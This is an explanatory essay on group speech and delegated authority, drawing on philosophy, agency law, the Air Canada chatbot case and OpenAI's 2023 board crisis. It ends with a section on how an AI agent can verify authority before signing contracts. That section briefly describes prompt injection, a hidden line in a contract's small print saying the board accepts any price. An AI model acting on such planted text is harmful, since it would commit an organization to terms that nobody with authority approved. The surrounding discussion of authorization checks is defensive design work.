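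Paterson's own view is that the speaker is whoever bears certain responsibilities for the speech act, such as keeping a promise or defending a claim. A *major speaker* takes on these responsibilities intentionally, while a *minor speaker* merely has them assigned to it. A group usually becomes a major speaker by authorizing a proxy in advance, within certain bounds. Suppose a king with the legal authority to declare war does so for a nation that never authorized him. The nation is only a minor speaker, so its citizens can consistently admit that it is at war and work to reverse the declaration.

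A group can also take responsibility afterwards for a statement it did not authorize. If a friend orders your dinner while you are away from the table, you can treat the order as yours or object to her presumption.

In a later article, Paterson considers when a principal is responsible for what a proxy does, just as if the principal had acted herself. According to Altner and Rachar's *Introduction* (2024), Paterson answers that the principal must have authorized the proxy, and the proxy must act in a way that is coherent from the principal's perspective. The second condition helps with cases where a proxy has wide powers and uses them absurdly.

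The three accounts can now be compared on the manager's announcement that the cooperative wants £400,000:

| What happened | Lackey | Ludwig | Paterson |
|---|---|---|---|
| She may answer questions about the terms of sale, and made her best guess | The cooperative said it, and must retract it if it is wrong | The cooperative can disavow the figure, unless she had the power to set a price | The cooperative said it, if the guess was within the bounds it accepted in advance |
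| The board had told her not to discuss money | Only the manager said it | The cooperative can disavow it | The cooperative is not a major speaker unless it takes up the statement later |
| She may answer questions about the terms of sale, and chose a figure high enough to wreck it | Only the manager said it | The cooperative can disavow it | Probably not the cooperative's, because the figure makes no sense from its perspective |

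The accounts differ most about the honest guess. Lackey asks whether the topic was within the manager's authority, Ludwig asks what the board intended to convey, and Paterson asks what the cooperative had made itself responsible for. Ludwig's test probably fits how a careful journalist would write the story, but it also lets the board send someone to answer questions and then disown any answer it dislikes.

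Lackey's account prevents this, but it makes whether the cooperative has spoken depend on the manager's private motives. If one manager gives the figure as a guess and another gives it as sabotage, only the first speaks for the cooperative, even though the farmer reads the same sentence in the newspaper in both cases.

### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, deals with the farmer's problem by distinguishing actual authority from apparent authority. Actual authority is what the principal has granted, expressly or by implication. Giving someone a job, for example, normally implies permission to do what the job requires. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority and the belief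 is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct.

In the 1964 English case *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties*, a property company's board let one of its directors act as managing director without ever appointing him to the post. He hired architects, and the company refused to pay them, saying he had lacked the authority to hire them. The Court of Appeal made the company pay because the board, by letting him run the business, had represented to outsiders that he had the usual powers of a managing director.

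An agent normally cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), a manager falsely told the other party to a deal that his superiors had approved a three-year charter of a ship. The other party knew that he could not agree to such a charter by himself, and the House of Lords held that the charter did not bind his employer. As Townsend and Lupin observe, people sometimes take someone to be speaking for a group when neither she nor the group thinks she is its spokesperson. If the group has done nothing to encourage the mistake, it has not given her apparent authority.

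Suppose the cooperative's manager then signs a contract to sell the farmer the field for £400,000. If the board had told inquirers to settle all terms with her, the contract probably binds the cooperative, even if the board had privately forbidden her to discuss money. The same might be true if the cooperative had always honoured the prices she quoted for land. If the farmer has only her word that the board approved the price, he probably cannot hold the cooperative to the contract.

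Without a contract, his position is weaker, because a price in a newspaper article is not normally an offer that a reader can accept. He could still argue that the cooperative carelessly gave him false information and should pay for the survey. A Canadian airline passenger won a claim of this kind in 2024.

### The airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare by applying within 90 days of the ticket's date. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within that time. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

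In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

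Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The decision therefore did not depend on whether the chatbot had apparent authority, and it does not bind other courts.

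It is hard to say that Air Canada *asserted* that refunds were available after travel. Lackey considers a committee whose three members each enter information into an automated system, which combines it into a public report that none of them has seen beforehand. She denies that the report is strictly the committee's assertion, since nobody intends to convey its conclusion and the committee could learn that conclusion from its own report. By the same reasoning, Air Canada asserted nothing about late refunds unless the chatbot itself could have the required intention. Paterson's view does not clearly avoid this result, because she still assumes that somebody, even if not the speaker, has the communicative intention. The tribunal did not have to settle whether the airline had made an assertion, since it was enough that the airline had carelessly given a customer false information.

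### Blame and compensation

A principal that has to pay may still wonder whether it did anything wrong and whether the proxy should bear the cost. On proxy responsibility, Garcia-Godinez distinguishes backward-looking blame, which requires people to answer for their part in the wrong, from forward-looking compensation, which concerns who should make good the damage.

Principal and proxy normally share the blame, because one had to authorize the act and the other had to carry it out. If a seller and his estate agent both know, or ought to know, that a house is defective, each is blameworthy for selling it without saying so. Either may have an excuse, such as ignorance that was not their fault. If only the seller could have known, he alone is to blame, and if the agent discovered the defect and hid it from him, she is to blame.

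Whoever authors an act owes compensation for the harm it causes, so the principal must compensate people harmed by acts within the power it granted. If the proxy exceeded that power, she must compensate them, though the principal may also be liable for failing to supervise her. On this account, a company must pay if its spokesperson makes an authorized announcement about product safeguards and the announcement causes damage. If she was negligent in following its instructions, however, the announcement is hers. Garcia-Godinez would likewise attribute a statement to the cooperative's manager if she had muddled a figure the board had given her. Lackey would say the company's spokesperson was bad at her job, but would still attribute the announcement to the company.

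Garcia-Godinez's account protects outsiders less well than the law does. He says that a proxy who exceeds her power owes compensation to the principal, so it is unclear whom the farmer should ask for his £2,000. In another of his examples, a company lets its spokesperson talk about a new product and later forbids her to reveal the price. She reveals it before hearing about the change. He thinks the company may argue that it isn't liable for the resulting harm, because she acted outside her amended authority. But an outsider who knew her as the company's spokesperson could not have known about the change either, and the company could have prevented the mistake by telling her. Apparent authority exists partly to protect outsiders in this position.

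Deliberate fraud raises another difficulty. Garcia-Godinez holds that nobody can authorize an act that they have no right to perform, so it seems that a company cannot authorize a fraudulent statement. Yet he includes the misinformation that the blood-testing company Theranos gave its investors among the wrongs that corporations commit through authorized agents. He could reply that Theranos had authorized its executives to inform investors, which is legitimate, and that they abused this power. But then he has to explain why they were still acting within that power when they abused it.

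### Statements without the matching attitude

A group can be answerable for a statement without holding the attitude it expresses. Lackey's explanation is that a client can authorize a lawyer to speak, act or even lie for her, but not to believe, want or know something for her. If a mother says she wants to have dinner wherever her daughter wants to go, she has let her daughter choose the restaurant, but her daughter's wishes have not become her own. So Lackey can hold that a group may assert something no member has considered, but cannot believe something unless some of its members do.

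A group can also believe something it has not asserted. Suppose a whistleblower in Philip Morris's press office announces that smoking causes emphysema, and the directors privately believe it. On Lackey's account, the company believes it too, but only the whistleblower has asserted it.

The manager's guess did not give the board any intention about the price. If the delegates vote for the figure at their next meeting, the cooperative will want £400,000 from then on. If they choose an auction instead, the cooperative will never have wanted that sum, but it may still owe the farmer the cost of his survey.

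## Whether delegated decisions are the group's will

If the delegates vote for £400,000, a newspaper will be right to report that "The cooperative wants £400,000", even if few of the 900 members want to sell at all. A member may also be right if she writes to the paper that nobody on her staircase wants the sale.

The newspaper attributes a decision to the cooperative, which we could check against the rules and the minutes. The member is talking about what the people in the cooperative want, which we could check only by asking them. A sentence like "The members have decided to sell" blurs the two claims, which helps those who have just won a vote present the result as what the members want.

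Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose all 900 members want a playground on the field and tell one another so, but the board never discusses it. The members clearly want the playground, yet the cooperative has not decided to build it. The cooperative did decide on the sale, but whether that was the members' will is in doubt.

Whether a delegated decision is the group's will also depends on what a member has to want. She might want the sale itself, or only want the board to decide, whatever it decides. Two friends who toss a coin to choose a film both want the coin to settle the matter, though one is disappointed by the result. Much of the dispute about delegated decisions is over whether wanting the procedure is enough to make the result one's own.

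### The case for the board

The members accepted rules that let a board decide, knowing that it would sometimes make decisions they disliked. A member who would have held the losers to the result if she had won can't fairly disown it because she lost. The members can also elect other delegates or change the rules. Pettit adds that members keep their power when they form a group agent, since they remain ultimately in charge of the voice they construct.

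Large groups need delegates, since nine hundred people can't debate every contract. This also seems to support treating the board's decisions as the group's will, because if that will consisted only of what members had decided together, most large organizations would hardly ever have one. But a group's need for delegates doesn't make their decisions its will, just as a child's need for a guardian doesn't make the guardian's choices the child's.

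A better argument concerns commitments. Pettit thinks companies probably could not do their work with creditors, customers and employees unless they could commit themselves. Companies never state some of their commitments. Where everybody expects everybody else to tell the truth, keep promises and respect property, a group that lets the expectation stand has in effect accepted it. Pettit calls these virtual commitments. If the sale of the field lapsed whenever a poll went against it, the cooperative could not honour its stated or virtual commitments, and buyers would have no good reason to pay for a survey.

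Similarly, someone who keeps a promise on a day when she would rather stay at home is still acting on her own will, because she made the promise. A group's will therefore can't be just whatever most of its members currently want. But this argument supports standing by a decision once it is made. It does not show that the board has to make the decision, since the cooperative could stand just as firmly by a vote of all its members.

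### Rousseau's objection

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that no assembly of deputies could decide for a people. The chapter is available in English as Standard Ebooks' *Deputies or Representatives*. Sovereignty consists in the general will, he says, and a will can't be represented because "it is either the same, or other". If the deputies will what the people will, the people could have declared it themselves, and if they will something else, it is not the people's will. Deputies are therefore only stewards and can't settle anything finally, and a law that the people have not ratified in person is not a law. He says the English think they are free, but are free only while electing a parliament.

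Rousseau later recommended deputies in his plans for Corsica and Poland, and most scholars have taken this as a concession to practicality. Urbinati (2012), in *Rousseau on the Risks of Representing the Sovereign*, argues that he was consistent, because he always distinguished delegates from representatives. Delegates may debate, advise and draft laws, as long as the people make the final decision. Representatives make the final decision themselves, which for Rousseau means that the people have given their sovereignty away, even if they still claim to have it. Representation also divides citizens into those who both make and obey the laws and those who only obey them.

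On Urbinati's reading, Rousseau asks less of citizens than his reputation suggests. He accepts elections and wants the people to ratify laws by a silent vote, without debate. A housing cooperative could easily meet that standard for its larger decisions. The board would negotiate the sale of the field and then send all 900 members a ballot paper. The argument from size has much less force for a cooperative than for a large state, and Rousseau himself doubted that a people could keep its sovereignty unless its city was very small.

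Rousseau also allows more delegation than his remark about the English implies. Law declares the general will, but he says the people can and should be represented in carrying it out. Suppose the members had voted at a general meeting that the cooperative should sell any land on which it can't safely build. The board would then be carrying out the members' own rule by selling the field, and Rousseau would have little to object to. But the board's finding that the field is unsafe would decide whether the rule applied. If the delegates adopted that finding without believing it, just to bring the field under the rule, the final decision would again be theirs rather than the members'.

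Gilbert's example of the friends with the coin suggests an answer to Rousseau's claim that a will is either the same or other. Jim may not want to stop when Jack says so, but he willed that Jack should decide, so the choice isn't foreign to his will. This reply is good when the permission is limited and the giver can revoke it, but it weakens as the permission becomes more general. A member who voted to let the board sell surplus land has willed something about the field, while one who accepted a rule book that says "the board shall manage the cooperative's affairs" has willed almost nothing about it.

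### What authorization leaves open

In *Hobbes's Concept of Representation—II*, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin thinks that Hobbes gives an incomplete account of representation when he defines a representative as someone whom others have authorized to act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes four views of representation that Pitkin distinguished in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The formal view considers how representatives get their positions and how constituents can punish or remove them. The symbolic view considers whether the people represented accept their representatives, the descriptive view whether representatives resemble those people, and the substantive view what representatives do for them. Every view except the formal one has a standard for judging how well a representative is doing. By formal standards, we can say only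 that a representative holds the position legitimately and that constituents can remove them.

Suppose one of the cooperative's wards consists mostly of young families, and a retired landlord has won its seat because nobody else stood. He dislikes children, his neighbours dislike him, and he votes to sell the only open ground nearby. His vote counts as much as any other delegate's. But if someone defends the sale by saying that the families' own representative voted for it, his formal status as their delegate gives that defence very little support.

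On Pitkin's view, a good representative promotes the interests of people who can judge for themselves, without their objecting to what she does in their name. She need not follow their instructions, but she has to be responsive to their wishes and should not be in serious and persistent conflict with them. A delegate who knew that the ground was contaminated might reasonably vote to sell it against her ward's wishes, but she would then owe the ward an explanation it could accept once it had the facts.

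A defender of the board can point out that Pitkin doesn't deny that a bad representative's vote is valid, and that delegates who fear losing their seats will try to act as their wards want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane Mansbridge doubts that the threat of removal works very well. She thinks constituents often do better to choose someone who already shares their aims, then have her explain and discuss her decisions. If the wards chose their delegates this way, the board's decisions would usually be close to what members want, even without instructions. The threat of removal is especially weak when a decision is hard to reverse. For example, the families can vote the landlord out next spring, but by then the field will belong to someone else.

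### How much a member agrees to by joining

The case for the board relies heavily on members having agreed to its rules, but many of them agreed only in a weak sense. Someone who joins a housing cooperative usually wants a flat. She can't negotiate the rules that come with it, and she may have nowhere else to live. Citizens born into their state had even less choice, and Ludwig counts most of them as acting members only if they have accepted the role.

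Pettit requires only that members knowingly go along with the rules. This is a sensible condition for a group to have a decision at all, but it doesn't show that the members endorse the decision, since people also knowingly go along with things they hate.

Maliks (2009), in *Acting Through Others*, describes two ways of dealing with thin consent. In John Locke's theory, people who join a society, expressly or tacitly, become obliged to follow majority agreements. For Immanuel Kant, agreement alone can't create an obligation. For example, someone who joins the Mafia and promises to extort and kill does not acquire a duty to do so. Kant's original contract is a thought experiment that tests whether a people *could* agree to a law, so it doesn't matter how little anyone actually agreed to.

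Kant's answer may explain why outvoted members should respect a decision, but it does not show that the decision expresses their will. A rule that everyone could accept might be one that nobody wanted. Maliks reports that Kant thinks a law can be legitimate even if the people mistakenly believe it was the wrong decision.

Maliks nevertheless defends the idea that people act *through* their representatives. The philosopher Jean Hampton called this idea nonsense and wrote of elected politicians, "They rule and we do not." In her view, citizens' only power is to remove their rulers at regular intervals, which gives the rulers an incentive to be responsive. Maliks replies that citizens can also exercise power between elections, by taking part in public argument that shapes what representatives do. On his account, representatives and citizens have to reason about policy together, from a point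 of view that anyone could take up and not from the interests of one faction. The representatives need not obey instructions or share their constituents' feelings.

On this view, whether the cooperative's members take part in a decision depends heavily on how its board behaves. If the board publishes the soil survey, invites objections and answers them before it votes, members have taken part even if it overrules them. They have taken no part if the delegates vote as an adviser told them to on the telephone, although the minutes might look the same. This seems the best reply to Rousseau, because it identifies something the members do besides choosing their delegates. It is also demanding, as Maliks accepts, since it requires well-informed people who talk a great deal to one another and to their representatives. And members who influence a decision still haven't made it. A member whose objection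 the board heard and rejected has less to complain about than one it ignored, but she still doesn't want the sale.

### 255 members out of 900

Even a board that obeys its wards can make a decision that most members do not favour. Suppose that each of the cooperative's nine delegates votes as most of her ward's 100 members wish. In five wards, 51 members favour selling the field, and in the other four, nobody does. The board approves the sale by 5 votes to 4, though only 255 of the 900 members (28%) support it.

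The result arises because the cooperative takes a majority of majorities, so a ward with 51 supporters counts for as much as a ward with 100 opponents. It can happen without anyone breaking a rule or ignoring an instruction. Unlike the discursive dilemma, which needs several connected questions, it involves only one. The same arithmetic can block a popular decision. If the numbers were reversed, the board would reject the sale even though 645 members favoured it.

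With many large wards, the share of members needed to carry a decision falls towards a quarter, since just over half the members in just over half the wards are enough. Low turnout reduces it much further. If only 41 people vote in each ward, 21 are a majority, and 105 members, fewer than 12%, can sell the field. A defender of the board may say that those who stayed at home chose to leave the matter to others. But Rousseau thought that people stop going to assemblies when they expect the general will to lose.

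These are extreme cases. If opinion about the field is spread evenly across the wards, the board's vote and a poll of the whole membership will usually agree. The calculation shows how far the two can differ even when everybody follows the rules.

One remedy is to let delegates use their own judgment. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that Parliament was not a "congress of ambassadors" for competing interests, and that the man they chose became a member of Parliament, not of Bristol. Delegates who considered the good of the whole cooperative would have to take account of the 645. But independence also removes a safeguard, because five independent delegates can vote to sell the field even if no other member wants to, while obedient delegates can't sell it unless at least 255 members want to.

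However, the delegates don't have to choose between these two roles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Rehfeld points out that whose good a representative aims at is a separate question from whose judgment she relies on. A delegate could aim at the good of all 900 members and also rely on their judgment, for instance by asking the board to poll everyone before it votes.

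The accounts of group attitudes treat the sale like this:

| Account | Has the cooperative decided to sell? | What is true of the 645 other members? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple summative account | No, because most members don't want to | Their opposition is the reason the cooperative doesn't want to sell |
| Hobbes | Yes | Each of them is an author of the sale |
| Tuomela | Yes | They ought to go along with it when acting as members |
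| Ludwig | Yes | Those who accepted the rules are agents of the sale, though they need not have intended it |
| Gilbert | Yes, if the members authorized the board together | They owe it to one another to support the sale as a body |
| Pettit | Yes | They acquiesce in it, willingly or not |
| Rousseau | Not until the members ratify it, unless it only carries out a rule they made | They have not yet had the last word |
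| Pitkin | Yes, in the formal sense | Whether the board acted *for* them depends on their interests and on how it answers their objections |

Only the simple summative account lets a poll settle whether the cooperative has decided. A defender of that account can say that the cooperative is selling the field without wanting to, as a person might sell a family home to pay a debt. But a reluctant seller has still decided to sell, and the buyer needs to know who can make that decision for the cooperative. Rousseau would not have relied on a poll of private preferences either, because he distinguished the general will from the sum of what individuals want.

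Most of the other accounts agree that the cooperative has decided to sell, but none of them implies that the 645 members want the sale. In his *Response to Michael Schmitz's paper*, Tuomela says that a group is cohesive and will keep strongly together when its members' private views match the ones they hold as members. If the board kept selling things against the wishes of the 645, it would still be the board, but the cooperative might not last much longer.

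### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A board can face opposition from almost everyone who works for it. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023), the company behind ChatGPT, announced that Sam Altman would leave his posts as chief executive and director, and that its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, would take over for the time being. The board of OpenAI, Inc., a nonprofit that the company called the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities", made the decision. The Guardian reported that this nonprofit controlled the commercial subsidiary that Altman had run.

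Another co-founder, Greg Brockman, also left. According to TIME, that left a board of four: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The board said it remained committed to OpenAI's mission "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all humanity". Artificial general intelligence means, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. The directors then replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear.

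The employees responded with a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. The number of signatures grew quickly, from more than 500 out of 700 employees (Fortune, 2023) to at least 725 out of about 770 (Good Morning America, *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted*, 2023), and then to 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of Monday (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). Sutskever, whom press reports had described as leading the move against Altman, said he regretted it and signed the letter too.

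The other three directors were still holding out, but they gave way within days. Altman returned as chief executive, and OpenAI got a new board. At the end of the month its chair, Bret Taylor (2023), wrote to staff and named "Adam and Larry" as his colleagues, meaning D'Angelo, who had kept his seat, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. He said that the board would focus on stabilizing the company, finding a qualified and diverse set of directors, and improving the company's governance, and that he planned to step down when this was done.

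Dismissing Altman and bringing him back were both OpenAI's decisions. The employees implicitly accepted this when they asked the directors to resign and to reinstate him, which only people with the directors' authority could do. If the staff's wishes had settled who ran OpenAI, they could have declared that Altman was still in charge.

The staff's power came from being able to withdraw. Pettit notes that the voice that speaks for a group binds its members as long as they don't leave the group or revolt within it. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave and were arguably already in revolt. One researcher wrote, in a post that The Guardian quoted, that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". On Ludwig's account, people who accept jobs in an organization become agents of what its board does, so the 747 seem, oddly, to have taken part in the dismissal they were protesting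 against. Ludwig could reply that they did take part, but that by threatening to resign they were threatening to withdraw the acceptance that made them agents of the board's actions.

The reversal of Altman's dismissal does not by itself show that the dismissal was never OpenAI's real will. The signatures are good evidence that the staff wanted him back, although some people may have signed the public letter because their colleagues had, or because they feared for their jobs. Investors also pressed the directors, according to The Irish Times.

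The larger problem is that the board did not hold its power for the benefit of OpenAI's employees. The cooperative exists for its members, who elect its delegates, so a poll of the members is at least relevant to what the board should do for them. OpenAI's staff did not elect its directors. The nonprofit was a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which meant it had to serve the public and not private interests. Its stated beneficiary was all humanity, which nobody can poll. Similarly, the trustees of a charitable hospital might be right to close a ward that every nurse wants to keep open, if the money would save more patients elsewhere. A petition from the nurses would not show that the hospital wanted to keep the ward.

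The employees' letter illustrates the difference. In it, the staff accused the directors of telling the company's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They offered this account of a private conversation as proof that the directors were unfit. The remark would be absurd in a firm that exists for its owners or workers, but it could be true for a nonprofit that controls a company in order to benefit humanity. That does not establish whether it was true in November 2023.

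The employees did appeal to the mission, however. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes their claim that the board's resignation would "best serve our mission, company, stakeholders, employees and the public". On this reading, they were arguing about what OpenAI's purpose required, and their numbers count as testimony from people who knew the organization well but whose own jobs were at stake. Their most serious complaint was that the directors never gave written evidence for their decision, although the company's leaders had repeatedly asked for it. If that is right, the board had the authority to dismiss Altman but failed to give the kind of account that Mansbridge expects of representatives. This strong criticism doesn't depend on treating the staff's wishes as OpenAI's will.

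Fortune reported that in 2025 OpenAI was trying to free itself from its nonprofit's control. Several former employees signed an open letter opposing the plan, and some also joined a court brief that accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to it. They were a small group, and their objections don't show what the 747 had thought about the mission in 2023. But their complaint makes sense only if OpenAI's purpose does not depend on what its current leaders and staff want.

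## How an AI system can tell who may decide for a group

When OpenAI's employees wanted Altman back, they knew whom to petition because everyone knew who the directors were. An AI system that works for an organization may have to work out who has authority from only a message and the files it can open. Engineers call such a system an AI agent if it uses a language model to plan a task and carries it out through other software, for example by sending emails or making payments. An agent can turn one person's instruction into an act of the whole organization, so it matters whether that person had the authority to give the instruction.

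Suppose the housing cooperative gives an AI assistant access to its mailbox, rules and minutes, and to the electronic signature it uses on contracts. In April the board resolves that, until the end of June, the manager may sign a contract on the cooperative's behalf to sell the field for £400,000 or more. In May an email arrives from the manager's address: "The board is happy with the farmer's offer. Please sign the attached contract and send it to his solicitor today."

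### Six questions about one email

Whether the assistant should sign depends on six questions, which people in an office usually answer without noticing. Each of them can have an awkward answer:

| Question | What might go wrong | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Which group is the manager acting for? | She also manages a neighbouring cooperative, and the contract doesn't make clear which one is selling | Ask her |
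| What matter does the instruction concern? | The contract also gives the farmer an option to buy the orchard next door | Leave it unsigned, tell her about the option, and refer it to the board if she wants to keep it |
| Which rules assign authority over that matter? | The rules reserve all sales of land for a general meeting of the members | Refuse, and point out the rule to her and the board |
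| Who holds the position now? | According to the minutes, she left the job last Friday | Refuse, and tell the board that someone is using her account |
| Is she acting in that position? | The buyer turns out to be a company that she owns with her brother | Refer the contract to the board |
| Does her authority have limits, and is it still in force? | The price is £380,000, or the board withdrew its resolution yesterday | Refuse, and offer to put the contract to the board |

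The order matters, because the assistant can't look up the right rules until it knows which group and which matter they have to cover.

Asking the manager is enough when she knows the answer better than anyone else, such as which cooperative she means, but not when the question is about her own power. If the assistant asks whether she may sell the orchard and she says yes, it still has only her word for it. The law takes a similar view of agents who vouch for their own authority, as the *Armagas* case showed. The assistant should check the minutes or ask the cooperative's secretary, using an address it already has on file rather than one from the email.

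The minutes may confirm that a manager still holds her position, but they can't show that she wrote an email sent from her account. Someone who had stolen her password would pass every check that relies on that account, so a sale of land is worth confirming with her by phone.

It is harder to tell whether she is acting as the manager. She might have written "I'd just sign the thing" to a friend on the board and copied the assistant in by accident. That would be a personal opinion, much like the remarks Lackey's spokesperson makes to his wife on holiday, and the assistant could clear it up by asking her a short question. If she is buying the field herself, she may be acting as both manager and buyer. She might still have formal authority, but the board would want to know she was the buyer before anyone signed.

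The farmer may be able to rely on apparent authority, but the assistant can read the minutes, so it should look for actual authority. The cooperative may also have to pay for the assistant's mistakes, because the law may protect the farmer. If the cooperative has let the assistant sign contracts for years, a court might well hold the cooperative to one that nobody with authority had approved, just as a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answer.

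While the assistant waits for the board to reply, it can fill in the contract and list what it still needs to know. These steps are easy to undo, unlike signing the contract. If it finds no rule about selling land, it should ask the board rather than assume the sale is allowed.

If all six answers are satisfactory, the assistant should sign. It does not have to find out whether most of the 900 members want the sale, since an authorized decision can be valid without their support.

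### What a valid login proves

Engineers have worked on parts of this problem as access control. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and concluded that few documented systems reliably meet three requirements they consider necessary: that every consequential action can be traced to a human being, is limited to what that person delegated, and can be contested afterwards.

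They distinguish *authentication*, which establishes who someone is, from *authorization*, which determines whether that person may do a particular thing. The manager's password is evidence about who sent the email, but not about whether she may sell an orchard. They also argue that a system should decide authorization each time an agent is about to affect something outside itself, instead of trusting it for a whole session after login. The cooperative's system would therefore check authorization before the assistant applied the signature and again before it sent the contract to the solicitor.

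To keep track of whose authority is in play, they arrange everyone and everything involved in a "principal hierarchy". They use "principal" more broadly than lawyers do, for any entity whose authority or accountability matters to the action. In the cooperative, the five layers would look like this:

| Layer | In the cooperative |
|---|---|
| Human user | The manager |
| Operator, meaning the organization that sets up the agent | The cooperative |
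| Main agent, which plans the task | The assistant |
| Sub-agents, which do parts of the task | A program that compares the contract with the board's resolution |
| Tools and services | The mailbox and the signature service |

Authority should never grow as it passes down the layers. A separate record should track where information came from, because the assistant needs permission to open the mailbox, but anyone can send text to it. An attacker might hide the sentence "The board accepts any price" in the contract's small print. Surapani and colleagues treat this trick, known as prompt injection, as a failure of authorization. The hidden sentence has no authority of its own, but if the assistant acts on it, it does so with the manager's authority.

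The hierarchy makes it possible to show that the assistant stayed within what the manager delegated and what the cooperative's settings allow. It is less useful for determining who may decide for the cooperative. Surapani and colleagues call the human user the source of legitimate authority, but here the user is the manager, whose power over the field comes only through the board. The board's resolution affects the result only if somebody has already entered it in the settings.

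Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that information can influence a decision without granting any authority. A trusted directory may show an assistant the right address for a report, but the directory can't approve sending more documents there. Likewise, the manager's remark that the board is happy is evidence that the board has approved the offer, and the minutes are better evidence, but only the board could give the approval.

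Approval can also lapse while the assistant is working. In their example, an assistant prepares a report, has someone review it, and queues it for delivery. If the reviewer then withdraws approval, the queued message is no longer valid. The cooperative's assistant might prepare the contract on Monday for signature on Friday, and the board might change its mind on Wednesday. A check on Monday would miss this, so the assistant has to check just before the signature takes effect.

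### Records of who may do what

All these checks need a source of information. In *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), that source is a record of who may act for an organization, in what role, for what purpose, within what limits and for how long, and whether several people must agree. When the organization changes someone's authority, it adds a linked entry and keeps the old one, so an auditor can find out what that person was allowed to do on any past date.

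The old entries prove what the organization granted, but not that the grant is still good. Their protocol therefore looks up the current version at the moment someone relies on it. An action may go ahead only if every one of these conditions is met:

- The system has identified the person or program with enough certainty.
- The record gives them valid authority.
- Current evidence and policy permit them to use it.
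- The transaction falls within its scope.
- Any necessary approvals are in place.
- The transaction respects the limits on budget and method of payment.

Under the protocol, a person can have authority without being free to use it. A company officer remains an officer while the company delays one of her payments for extra checks. If the cooperative's board asked for another review of the contract, the manager would keep her authority but have to wait.

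Two further features deal with failures that an office might easily overlook. First, a person might approve one version of a document and the system then send another, so the protocol ties each approval to a digital fingerprint of the exact transaction. If someone changed the payee's account number after approval, the fingerprint would no longer match. In the example of the field, this would stop anyone from adding the orchard to the contract after the board had read it. Second, an assistant that may spend £5,000 might receive two requests for £3,000 at the same moment. Each is within the limit, but together they exceed it, so the protocol sets aside the money for one before checking the other.

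Under this design, an AI agent has only the limited authority a person grants it, and it can act within that limit without asking anyone. If a payment goes to a new recipient, exceeds the limit or can't be reversed, a person with independent authority must approve that exact payment.

All five authors are executives of ChainIT, the company behind the protocol, so their paper describes a design and is not independent evidence that it works. The design also has limits in principle. As they acknowledge, requiring a secret key makes a copied credential harder to misuse but does not stop malicious software already running inside the legitimate program. The record also cannot show whether the manager is using her power for the cooperative's benefit or her brother's, unless somebody has recorded the connection.

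The record covers what the organization has granted to people and programs. *Overlaying Governance*, by the Huawei researchers Ibrahim and Li (2026), focuses on what happens when people delegate some of their authority to AI agents, which may delegate part of it to other agents. It models delegation on contracts, with conditions and an end date. An employee might let an agent read her email only while it is running inside the company's network. No agent can pass on more authority than it has, so a program that may edit proposals but not budgets cannot let another program edit budgets.

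Their framework is an addition to access systems that organizations already use. In the systems they build on, permission is a matter of belonging to a set:

Check(*u*, *r*, *o*) is true if and only if *u* belongs to Users(*o*, *r*)

Here *u* is a person, *o* is an object such as a contract, and Users(*o*, *r*) is the set of people who have relation *r* to *o*, such as those who may sign it. The addition requires an agent to satisfy the delegation's conditions as well as the organization's existing rules. Ibrahim and Li prove properties of the combined system and measure how much it slows down checks on large artificial data sets.

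Software that enforces delegation rules everywhere can guarantee that an assistant never does more than the manager could have done herself. But if the list of people who may sign contracts still includes last year's manager, the software will apply the rules correctly and still allow her assistant to sign.

### When the records and the practice disagree

Software may perfectly enforce a record of who may decide while the people in the organization go by something else. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026), by an independent researcher, argues that this is common and that human employees have quietly compensated for it. A clerk who gets an odd request asks around and finds out whose word really matters. An AI agent that works only from the official settings cannot notice that they are wrong.

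Shariff's example is a consumer goods company whose pricing policy says that a regional director must approve discounts above ten per cent. A new director has just taken over, but sales staff still take difficult cases to her predecessor because they trust him and he knows the customers, although his new post gives him no power over prices. The pricing software still lists him as the approver, so it would block the new director, who is entitled to decide. The sales and finance departments calculate discounts differently and may disagree about whether a deal exceeds ten per cent. Staff approve urgent deals by phone and fill in the form afterwards, so the log is misleading about who decided and when.

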